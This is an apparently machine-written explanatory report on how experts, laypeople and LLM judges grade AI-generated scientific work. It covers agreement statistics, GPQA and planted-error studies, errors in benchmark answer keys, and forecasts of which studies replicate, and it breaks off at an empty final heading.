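# Expert and Non-Expert Grading of AI-Generated Scientific Work

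## What is graded, by whom, and what makes a grade valid

AI systems now write answers to scientific questions, literature reviews, research proposals, mathematical proofs, whole papers and peer reviews. Much of this work has no automatic test of quality, so developers and researchers ask people to grade it. These graders range in expertise from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a fee, to the few scientists who study the exact question. Both groups may give the same kind of grade, such as a score out of ten or a vote for the better of two texts, without measuring the same thing.

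Suppose an AI system writes a report on whether a certain gut bacterium affects sleep. An ordinary user who sleeps badly gives it 9 out of 10 because it is clear and answers her question. A microbiologist who works on soil bacteria gives it 7 because the biology looks sound but the report ignores diet, which affects both gut bacteria and sleep. A researcher who ran one of the cited experiments gives it 3 because it presents his result in twelve mice as a result in people and omits the later study in which his group failed to replicate it.

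All three may have graded carefully. The user can judge whether the report is clear to someone like her, probably better than the man with the mice can. But she would have given the same 9 if half the claims had been false, so her grade isn't evidence about whether they are true.

### Kinds of rater

Expertise comes in degrees and is specific to a subject. The social scientists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people with no expertise in a field, people who have learned enough to talk competently with its practitioners, and people who can contribute to its work. The same person can have different levels of expertise on different questions, even within a single evaluation. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), four computer scientists picked questions within or near their own field and graded AI-written reports on them. The same four, joined by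 a mathematician, then wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately and graded the resulting reports.

Each study needs to define "expert". *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) required at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some experience of working in it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a much narrower standard, matching 45 scientists to papers by subfield.

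A *lay rater* has no training in the field of the work, like the user who sleeps badly. A *non-expert* has no specialist knowledge of the exact subject. This group includes lay raters and educated people from other fields, such as a physicist reading the sleep report. A *near-expert* has training in the broad field but does not work on the specific question, like the soil microbiologist. A *deep expert* does research on the specific question. Each of these groups is a *rater type*, defined by what its members know about the subject.

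A good grader needs care and grading skill as well as knowledge. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had labelled or graded data, and several attributed mistakes to fatigue or to shortcuts such as scanning for keywords. A tired expert can miss an error that a patient student would catch. Grading skill means applying a scale the same way to the first item and the fiftieth. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, notes that novices become more consistent with feedback and worked examples. A study that compares well-paid experts with hurried crowdworkers therefore varies at least knowledge and care at the same time.

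### Qualities a grade may describe

A single overall grade for the sleep report mixes several qualities:

- *Factual correctness*: whether the claims are true.
- *Support by sources*: whether the cited papers back the claims attached to them. A true claim can carry a useless citation, and a faithful summary of a bad study can be false.
- *Completeness*: whether the report covers what a good answer must cover. The reader has to know what is missing, which makes this hard for a newcomer.
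- *Novelty*: whether an idea or result is new, which depends on knowing the earlier literature.
- *Importance*: whether it matters if it is right.
- *Clarity*: whether the intended reader can follow it.
- *Usefulness*: whether that reader can do something with it.

Some evaluations grade correctness, significance and evidence separately. Kim and colleagues asked scientists to grade individual criticisms from peer reviews. The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they judged its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. This order prevents graders from rewarding an impressive-sounding objection to a problem the paper does not have.

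When graders give only an overall preference, they decide for themselves how much each quality matters, and their choices seem to vary with their knowledge. Xu and colleagues read 50 justifications by their experts and 50 by crowdworkers who had compared answers from WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times, while experts treated completeness as decisive 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which can be judged without expertise. Both groups cited ease of understanding as a deciding factor equally often. The comparison is rough because the groups judged different questions, and the crowdworkers' justifications were optional and about a third as long as the experts'.

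### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. *Validity* is how well a rating measures the quality it is used to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) connects each with a kind of error. Random error lowers reliability by scattering the scores when the procedure is repeated. Systematic error lowers validity by pushing scores in the same direction every time, so checking for consistency will not reveal it.

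Suppose a report makes 100 factual claims, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. All the true claims have citations. The false claims include 29 that cite papers that do not support them and 11 that have no citation. Two lay raters mark each claim as correct or incorrect, and both accept every claim that has a citation. Each rater also accidentally accepts one uncited claim, but not the same one.

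The two raters give the same mark to 98 of the 100 claims, but each accepts 30 of the 40 false claims, including 29 that both accept. Adding more raters with the same habit would cancel out the accidental slips but not those 29 mistakes. These are *shared errors*, mistakes that raters of one type tend to make together, so averaging does not remove them.

Shared errors of this sort appear in real data. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. The study covered emotional support rather than science, but averaging cannot remove a bias that runs in the same direction across so many components.

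James warns that even experts, if they are a homogeneous group, can agree closely while amplifying their shared biases. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees conceded that high agreement need not mean correct labels, yet felt they had to reach it before outsiders would accept their data. Few evaluators ask the same rater to grade the same item twice, which would separate a rater's inconsistency from real differences of opinion between raters. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported doing so.

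### Putting numbers on agreement and preference

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same mark, 98% in the example. It flatters raters who use one mark nearly all the time, since they would often coincide by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each lay rater accepted 90 claims and rejected 10, so $P_e$ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.89. The same formula can compare one rater with the truth. The rater marked 70 of the 100 claims correctly and chance would give 58, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

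With this correction, two graders can agree often and still have a low kappa. Suppose two scientists judge the same 100 criticisms from peer reviews, and each calls 90 of them correct. They both accept 82 and both reject 2, so they agree on 84. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is only 0.11. Even if both were careful, their agreement mostly reflects their shared view that criticisms are usually correct, and it gives little help in finding the bad ones. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experienced researchers compared pairs of research proposals on their likely citation impact. They agreed less often than the scientists in the example, 80.0% of the time, but their kappa was much higher, at 0.625. The two had only 15 pairs in common, so one changed vote would move the percentage by almost seven points.

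Researchers often translate kappa into words, calling anything above about 0.6 "substantial". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, notes that this scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. He surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them reported no chance-corrected agreement figure. He hand-picked the papers, so this proportion is not a reliable estimate for the whole field.

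*Rank correlation* measures whether two graders put items in the same order. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of items the graders order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. With four reports there are six pairs, so if the graders disagree about one pair, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho also compares orderings, but uses the differences between the two ranks each item receives. Neither statistic reflects differences in severity. If one grader scores four reports 9, 8, 7 and 6 and another scores them 6, 5, 4 and 3, their rank correlation is perfect even though the second grader scores every report three points lower.

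Graders can agree on the quality of individual outputs (*item-level agreement*) or on the order of whole systems once each system's grades are averaged over many outputs (*system-level agreement*). Averaging reduces random error, so a noisy group of graders can rank the systems correctly and still judge individual reports unreliably.

A *pairwise preference* is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. It spares the grader from deciding what a 7 means. It does not settle what "better" means, and Xu and colleagues' experts often disagreed because they valued different properties of the answers. An *Elo score*, a method borrowed from chess, turns many such votes into one strength estimate for each system. The model behind it gives the probability that system A wins a vote against system B:

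$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 points to odds of ten to one. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the scores would not change if every system improved or worsened by the same amount. The top-ranked system may therefore still produce bad work. The scores also depend on who voted. A million votes from lay raters can make an Elo score very precise, but it is still a prediction of how lay raters will vote.

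### Evidence from outside the raters

An *independent check* is evidence of quality that does not come from the raters, so even a deep expert's grade does not count as one. Harvey and colleagues similarly argue that "gold labels", the expert answers that many evaluators treat as the truth, are proxies for it. In the sleep example, the third grader's 3 deserves more weight than the user's 9 on matters of fact, but he might be defending his own paper.

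| Independent check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether an answer matches one that is already known | Mistakes in the key; questions with no settled answer |
| Replication | Whether a finding appears again when researchers repeat the study | Whether a failure reflects a false finding or a weak or altered repeat |
| Formal proof | Whether a statement follows from its assumptions, as proof-checking software verifies line by line | Whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and whether it is interesting |
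| Software tests | Whether code gives the right output on the tested inputs | Inputs that nobody tested; how easy the code is to maintain |
| Executed experiment | How a research idea turns out when someone carries it out | Whether a poor result comes from the idea or from the execution |
| Comprehension test | Whether readers took in what a text told them | Whether the text was true |

Several of these checks can test whether scientific work is correct, but almost none can quickly show whether it is important, so even well-funded evaluators rely on opinion to judge importance.

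### Why evaluators use non-experts and language models

Evaluators use non-expert graders mostly because specialists are scarce and expensive. Seven of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees said that cost and time kept them from using expert graders regularly. Kim and colleagues' scientists spent 469 hours on the reviews of 82 papers, which would be hard to repeat for every new model. A narrow question may have only a few dozen deep experts, some of whom wrote the work under discussion. Lay raters are available by the thousand and can return grades the same day.

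A better reason to use lay raters is that they are the readers of any text meant for the public, so their view of its clarity is the one that counts. James also notes that pooled non-expert labels can be highly reliable on general tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. But non-experts may misread the specialised concepts in legal texts, and most scientific work surely poses the same problem.

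The *LLM judge* has become a third option besides expert and non-expert graders. It is a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, that grades another model's output. Chehbouni and colleagues identify four reasons researchers give for using LLM judges, and doubt all of them: low cost, scale, ability as evaluators and resemblance to human judgement. Researchers usually support the claim of resemblance by showing that the judge's grades correlate with human grades, but if the human grades are invalid, a judge that reproduces them is invalid too.

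*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared LLM judges with human experts and found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Even a judge with a correlation of 0.94 could rank answers well but score all of them too generously.

Adding more LLM judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges grading the same items. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, which divides ten by 1 + 9 × 0.21, the panel carries about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, an analyst who ignored the shared errors would have declared one system significantly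 better when the corrected analysis found no significant difference.

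## Whether non-experts can find errors in answers with a known key

With an answer key, researchers can test graders as well as AI systems and find errors that graders share. They have done this by asking people to answer hard questions themselves and by planting errors in good answers to see who notices them.

### Skilled people outside their field

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search alone. AI developers use GPQA to compare models, but Rein and colleagues first tested the questions on people, so their results are also evidence about raters.

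The experts held or were working towards a PhD in the field of the question. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary, describes the non-experts as PhD candidates in other fields who had an incentive to do well. They could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. They still answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for experts, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Each question has four options, so random guessing would give 25%.

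Correcting for chance, as kappa does, makes the gap clearer. If the raters knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, the non-experts knew (0.34 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 12%, and the experts knew 53%. People can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, so these percentages are not literal measures of what they knew. Still, half an hour of searching seems to have helped the non-experts very little.

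The experts' 65% also needs explanation, since the questions were in their own field. GPQA's creators read all the experts' responses and explained the figure in a post on an NYU site. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question writer, the expert later described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The remaining 26% is a mix of mistakes the experts didn't notice and faulty questions. These figures cover every question the writers submitted, before any filtering.

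Most AI developers now report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, Diamond includes only questions that the experts answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. Non-expert accuracy on Diamond is therefore low because of how the questions were selected, and it can't be used to measure non-experts' ability. Non-experts scored 34% on the wider set, but specialists designed those questions to be hard for outsiders, so a physicist would surely do better on an average biology question.

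### Answering a question and grading an answer

The non-experts in GPQA answered questions rather than judging someone else's answers, as a grader does. But each question listed the correct answer among four options, so they only had to recognise it, and they mostly failed. This suggests that grading may not be much easier for non-experts than answering, even though people can often recognise a solution they could never have found.

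Graders can usually see the reasoning behind an answer, which a multiple-choice option doesn't show. This can help a good deal, because a grader who finds a wrong formula or an arithmetic mistake can reject the argument without knowing the right answer. Accepting the argument is harder, because every step has to be correct. But the reasoning may also persuade a reader who would have doubted the answer alone.

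*FindTheFlaws* (2025) turned GPQA Diamond into a grading task of this kind. Twenty specialists, 17 of whom had finished a relevant PhD, checked step-by-step solutions and then wrote flawed versions that led to wrong answers. They tried to make the flaws convincing to non-experts who had a calculator and time to look up formulas online. The test is therefore deliberately hard, and a grader who fails it might still catch the errors that AI systems make by accident. Researchers also try to help non-experts with written critiques and debates, but GPQA's non-experts worked without them.

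AI systems now outscore many of the people who grade them. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out, and OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra. If a system answers 96 of 100 questions correctly, a specialist working alone gets 74 right, and their mistakes are unrelated, then a specialist who marks down every answer that differs from her own will reject about 25 correct answers to catch three or four wrong ones. This example understates specialists' accuracy on Diamond, because the 74% comes from the unfiltered questions and Diamond leaves out those that the experts got wrong. It still shows why someone grading a strong system can't simply work out her own answer and compare, but has to read the system's reasoning and be willing to change her mind.

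### Planted errors that anyone could catch

GPQA's non-experts had time and motivation but lacked knowledge. In two studies from 2023, knowledge hardly mattered, and the raters differed mainly in care and reading skill.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) chose 40 questions that needed no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and corrected the results by hand. The major errors were blatant. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

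The crowd raters were 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, all with long records of approved work. The "experts" were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, so in this report's terms they were well-educated non-experts. Both groups chose the better of two answers or declared a tie, and Wu and Aji fitted Elo scores to the votes. The table shows how many Elo points a correct 100-word answer lost when one feature changed.

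| Change to a correct 100-word answer | Crowdworkers | Master's graduates | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to about 50 words | −121 | −133 | −386 |
| About three major factual errors added | −66 | −270 | −621 |
| Grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner added | −76 | −54 | −711 |

Crowdworkers penalised a short answer almost twice as heavily as one with three major errors. The graduates weighed these flaws more sensibly, though they also marked down short answers. GPT-4 marked answers down for factual errors, but even more for bad grammar.

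Because nobody had asked the crowdworkers to put accuracy first, Wu and Aji also had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors scored 955 among crowdworkers, and correct short answers scored 963. The 8-point gap means that crowdworkers preferred the correct answer about 51% of the time. The graduates' scores were 787 and 1040, which means they preferred the correct answer about 81% of the time. The graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, or about 33 for each version of the answers, so small differences between their scores mean little, but a 253-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

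Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference while recruiting raters for *LONGEVAL*, a study of long summaries. Candidates read a science fiction story and judged whether it supported highlighted clauses in a summary. The researchers had altered half of the clauses, such as by swapping a name or adding a "not". Mechanical Turk workers with a quality badge judged 62% of the clauses correctly. Freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, who had professional writing experience, judged 90% correctly.

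These percentages are accuracies on a yes-or-no task where guessing would give about 50%, not the share of planted errors that each group found. With the correction used for GPQA, the crowdworkers knew the answer for 24% of the clauses and the freelancers for 80%. Agreement was also very low among the crowdworkers, with a kappa of 0.15, compared with 0.71 among the freelancers.

Checking whether a story supports a sentence about its plot doesn't require a degree, but the story runs to about 5,000 words. Nearly all the freelancers who answered a later questionnaire thought they had to read the whole source, and most also used keyword searches, especially when a clause turned out to be wrong. When Krishna and colleagues highlighted the passages most likely to be relevant, accuracy did not improve (92%, against 93% without highlights). The work was mostly patient reading, and it seems the freelancers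 did it while many of the crowdworkers did not. The comparison between the two groups was an informal trial during recruitment, so it can't separate diligence from reading skill or pay.

Subject matter affected agreement somewhat, even among careful raters. Three of the freelancers, who had experience reading biomedical articles, later checked summaries of such articles clause by clause. Agreement was lower on these summaries (kappa 0.53) than on the stories (0.74).

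Both studies are now mostly of historical interest as measurements, because the models and hand-made errors date from 2023 and today's leading systems are unlikely to recommend Floga. Their lesson about raters still applies. Where specialists do better than hurried crowdworkers, a careful non-expert might have done just as well for less money. This can work only if the grader has the evidence and can understand it. GPQA's non-experts had access to the whole web but could not use it well enough.

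### Errors that take subject knowledge

A study could isolate the effect of knowledge by giving equally careful experts and non-experts the same scientific texts, with errors in known places. Each available study lacks some part of this design.

*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to testing non-experts against a known key. It was part of ReproNLP, a project in which research groups repeat each other's human evaluations, and it repeated a 2022 experiment by August and colleagues on 300 machine-written definitions of scientific terms. Two PhD students in psychology marked whether each definition contained a factual error, searching the internet when they were unsure. Two medical students then rated the 174 medical definitions, and two people trained in physics rated the 42 physics definitions.

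| Raters | Definitions | Both found an error | Agreement on whether there was an error | Agreement on how serious it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology PhD students | 300 | 54.0% | 0.466 | 0.132 |
| Medical students | 174 | 58.6% | 0.682 | 0.507 |
| Physics student and physicist | 42 | 92.9% | 0.790 | 0.369 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Florescu and colleagues conclude that only experts in the field should evaluate scientific definitions, but their figures give this limited support. There was no answer key, so a higher alpha is evidence of reliability but not of validity. There were also only two raters of each type, and the psychologists' figure covers all 300 definitions, so it does not show how they did on the medical or physics subsets alone.

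The physics result is especially fragile. The percentages imply that the two physicists both found an error in 39 definitions, both accepted two, and disagreed about one. If one physicist had rejected one of the two definitions they both accepted, alpha would have dropped from 0.79 to about 0.48.

The change in the systems' ranking is more worrying. In the 2022 experiment, both raters found errors in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's. The psychologists' figures were 57% and 54%, so the large difference between the two systems almost disappeared. Some of the original raters were also study authors, while the psychologists were outsiders. They spent about three hours on the task, or 36 seconds per definition, though Florescu and colleagues had expected it to take six hours. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which ranking was more accurate.

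Fluent, well-organised answers that are wrong all the way through pose a different problem, since there may be no single slip to notice. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots that give such answers. For each, they gave a standard version of ChatGPT ten papers from viXra, an archive for physics outside the mainstream, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. One chatbot covered gravitational waves and the other the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. When asked whether this number could follow from the best way of packing spheres, the second chatbot said yes, although physicists know of no such connection.

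Two physics professors marked the full answers for correctness. They gave ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 out of 10 on every question, and the altered chatbots no more than 2. Their marks for the ordinary answers differed by as much as four points, but both recognised the fringe physics at once. They had chosen the viXra papers and set the questions, so they knew what to look for.

Collins and colleagues argue that lay users would not see the difference, but they did not test this on any. They inferred it from how fluent the answers were and from their own experience, since the three authors who are not physicists could not have told the answers apart without help. The inference is plausible and fits the GPQA results. But three authors are a small and unusual sample, and a sceptical reader with a search engine might well discover that most physicists reject these theories. The paper is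 good evidence that a fluent answer can be worthless, but it does not show how often lay users would notice. Experiments on wrong medical answers have measured lay trust directly.

One of the three non-physicists, the sociologist Harry Collins, is unusual because he has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed for one in blind question-and-answer tests. For the same paper, he wrote a prompt about a collision between a black hole and a neutron star of ten solar masses, although no neutron star can exceed about 2.5. Only one or two of the chatbots he tried flagged the error. So a person with no physics degree can learn to write prompts that expose AI systems' mistakes, though few evaluators will want to wait for graders to gain that much experience.

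People with relevant training can also miss planted flaws. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers compared original designs for machine-learning research with versions that contained a planted flaw. The reviewers were nine late-stage PhD students and PhD graduates in the field, plus 83 people from a professional annotation company. They picked the original in 123 of 210 cases (59%), picked the tampered version in 73 and could not decide in 14. The sample deliberately included many items that were difficult for AI models. On the hardest group, reviewers picked the original in 40 of 79 cases.

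A reviewer who votes for the tampered version is not always wrong, since the change may have done no harm to the design or may even have improved it. *Tampered ML* used the reviewers' votes to check the answer key for such faulty items.

### Errors in the experts' own keys

Experts write most answer keys for scientific questions, and experts make mistakes even under good conditions. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area, had proposed the research questions, and had picked the three reports they felt most confident about. They knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. They were right on 60.8% of the claims with known answers.

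Experts sometimes trust a bad source. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285 graduate disciplines, took some of its questions from exercise websites. Some expert annotators treated these sites' answers as confirmation of their own, and the project later spent considerable time and money correcting the errors. Several AI models gave the same wrong answers with the same wrong reasoning. An uncorrected key would have given the models credit for these answers and marked graders wrong for rejecting them.

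The most prominent dispute over a key concerns *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of these agents and a group of human experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. The LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's own figure for the contradicted answers, which is 29%, give or take 3.7 points.

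FutureHouse has an interest in showing that its agent can find such errors, and a published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. An update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the exam's makers later did their own check and put the figure at 18%. Their estimate for a health-focused subset rises from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to reject a question, so much of the disagreement may come from how many experts have to object.

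The way the exam's makers chose questions probably made this worse. They kept a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and when the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 questions with correct keys and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys survive, because a model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. The filter alone raises the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers could have caught many of them, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

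Expert-vetted problems can contain errors even in mathematics, where answers do not depend on a changing experimental literature. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that a new version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The wiki systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of an original 350. The corrections changed problem statements as well as the procedures for marking answers, so the 42% is not a count of wrong answers. Still, specialists had approved many problems that needed repair. A single problem can take a researcher several days to solve and presumably nearly as long to check.

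Errors in an answer key limit how well a test can measure graders' accuracy. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect grader will agree with the key only 82% of the time, and a grader who scores higher must be repeating some of the key's errors. GPQA has this problem on a smaller scale. The specialists who worked on *FindTheFlaws* marked seven Diamond questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers, and original GPQA reviewers had already expressed doubt about several of these questions.

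Rechecking every question would be impractical for most large tests. In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) propose looking first at the pattern of answers from many AI models. On a sound question, models with high overall scores should usually do better than models with low ones. If the strong models' answers mostly disagree with the key and the weak models' answers match it, the key may be wrong, and an expert reviews the question. The expert may still miss the error if they learned the same wrong answer as the person who wrote the key.

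## Laypeople and researchers predicting which studies replicate

Most research findings have no known correct answer to check against, but researchers can test some of them by repeating the study. If people predict the result beforehand, the replication also tests their judgement. Since the early 2010s, psychologists and economists have replicated enough studies to test both laypeople and researchers this way. Humans designed and wrote up all the original studies, so these tests are only indirect evidence of how well people judge AI-written work.

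### Lay predictions for 27 studies

The best-known evidence that laypeople can judge science is *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), by the University of Amsterdam psychologists Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers. They asked 233 people about 27 prominent findings. None of the participants had a PhD in psychology or a professional background in social science. The researchers recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, on social media and among first-year psychology students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*.

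Two large projects had already repeated all 27 studies, and 14 of the findings had replicated. Participants read a short, plain-language description of each study's hypothesis, method and result. One description said that people who compared themselves with a highly respected and liked person then reported lower well-being. Participants predicted whether the finding would replicate and rated their confidence.

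The 123 people who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. Another 110 also saw the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the original data favoured an effect over no effect, and a verbal label for it, such as "moderate evidence". They were right 67% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and predicting success every time would give 52%.

The group did much better on findings where most people agreed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a blog post by the three psychologists, ranks the findings by participants' average confidence. Nine of the ten findings that participants trusted most had replicated, and none of the four they trusted least had. They were divided on the other 13, of which five had replicated. The one finding in the top ten that had not replicated was from the study of comparisons with a respected person. Many people have presumably felt worse next to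 someone more successful, and that experience may have led participants to make the same mistake.

Participants were also too optimistic, predicting success about 75% of the time, as Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou told Social Science Space in *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020). If that rate holds for the people who saw only descriptions, their 59% accuracy implies that they predicted success for about 83% of the findings that replicated and 67% of those that did not. A single lay reader would then be right 57% of the time when predicting success and 64% of the time when predicting failure. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou suggest treating lay doubt as a sign that researchers should collect more evidence before they believe a result.

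### Researchers predicting results from the same projects

The 27 studies came from Many Labs 2, which repeated psychology findings in many laboratories at once, and the Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Researchers had made their own predictions for both projects. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these predictions with those from two earlier projects. The forecasters first gave probabilities in a survey, then traded in a prediction market, where a contract paid out if a finding replicated. The contract's final price served as the group's forecast.

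| Forecasters | Findings | Correct | Best score from giving the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, description only | 27 | 59% | 52% |
| Lay readers, with strength of evidence | 27 | 67% | 52% |
| Researchers' survey, Many Labs 2 | 24 | 67% | 54% |
| Researchers' market, Many Labs 2 | 24 | 75% | 54% |
| Researchers' survey, Social Sciences Replication Project | 21 | 86% | 62% |
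| Researchers' market, Social Sciences Replication Project | 21 | 86% | 62% |

Over both projects, the researchers' surveys were right about 34 of 45 findings (76%) and their markets about 36 (80%). These results look clearly better than the lay readers', but the table can't show how much of the advantage came from expertise. The study sets only partly overlap, with 27 findings for the lay readers and 45 for the researchers. The researchers' percentages also describe one pooled forecast per finding, whereas the lay percentages appear to count individual answers. If 60% of a crowd were right about each finding, its members would score 60% on average and its majority vote would score 100%. The researchers could also read the original papers and the replication plans, and they traded for money.

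Researchers were too optimistic as well. Across all 103 findings in the four projects, the researchers surveyed predicted, as a group, a replication rate of 61%, but only about half replicated. As with lay readers, their predictions of failure were more informative than their predictions of success. They expected 22 findings to fail and were right about 20, but only 48 of the 81 findings they expected to replicate did.

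### Beginners and experienced raters on the same claims

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct comparison. It came from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded to find faster ways of assessing research. The researchers gave the same claims to 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates, and 98 experienced raters, mostly graduate students and academics. The experienced raters knew more about statistics and research methods, but neither they nor the beginners had expertise in all the subjects covered. Raters estimated the probability that each claim would replicate, discussed it with their group and then gave a second estimate.

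Researchers completed 29 replications large enough to be informative, and 19 succeeded. After discussion, beginners' individual forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 69% of the claims, compared with 61% for experienced raters. When Marcoci and colleagues pooled the forecasts within each discussion group, the gap narrowed to 66% versus 64%.

Neither the beginners nor the experienced raters showed much ability to tell good claims from bad ones. Predicting success every time would have scored 66%, and neither group's forecasts had a statistically significant correlation with the outcomes. The beginners were more optimistic, which probably helped them because most claims in the set held up, so their score doesn't show that they are as good as experienced raters.

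A forecast based only on the original study's p-value did better than both groups, at 76%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a smaller value counts as stronger evidence.

Across all 100 claims in the study, including those nobody repeated, forecasts correlated with prices in a separate prediction market at 0.68 for experienced raters and 0.35 for beginners. Experienced people seem to share a way of judging studies, but it did not make them detectably more accurate here.

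*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports on SCORE's main set of human forecasts, which covered 3,000 published papers. The forecasts could be checked against only 37 replications. Prediction markets were right 73% of the time and structured discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two papers. With either method, a paper that replicated had about a 76% chance of receiving a higher forecast than one that did not.

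Computer models can reach similar accuracy. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on earlier replications, and the models correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes in a new set. Results were less consistent in a later public competition, described in Tyner (2026), *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. In the first round, the replication rates of the claims that entries rated highest and lowest differed by only four percentage points, and no entry beat a forecast of 50% for every claim. In the second round, about 78% of the highest-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest-rated.

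No published study seems to compare novices, experts and language models on the same claims. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compares markets of researchers, markets of software agents and mixed markets, but it has no group of lay traders.

### Plausibility, strength of evidence and plain language

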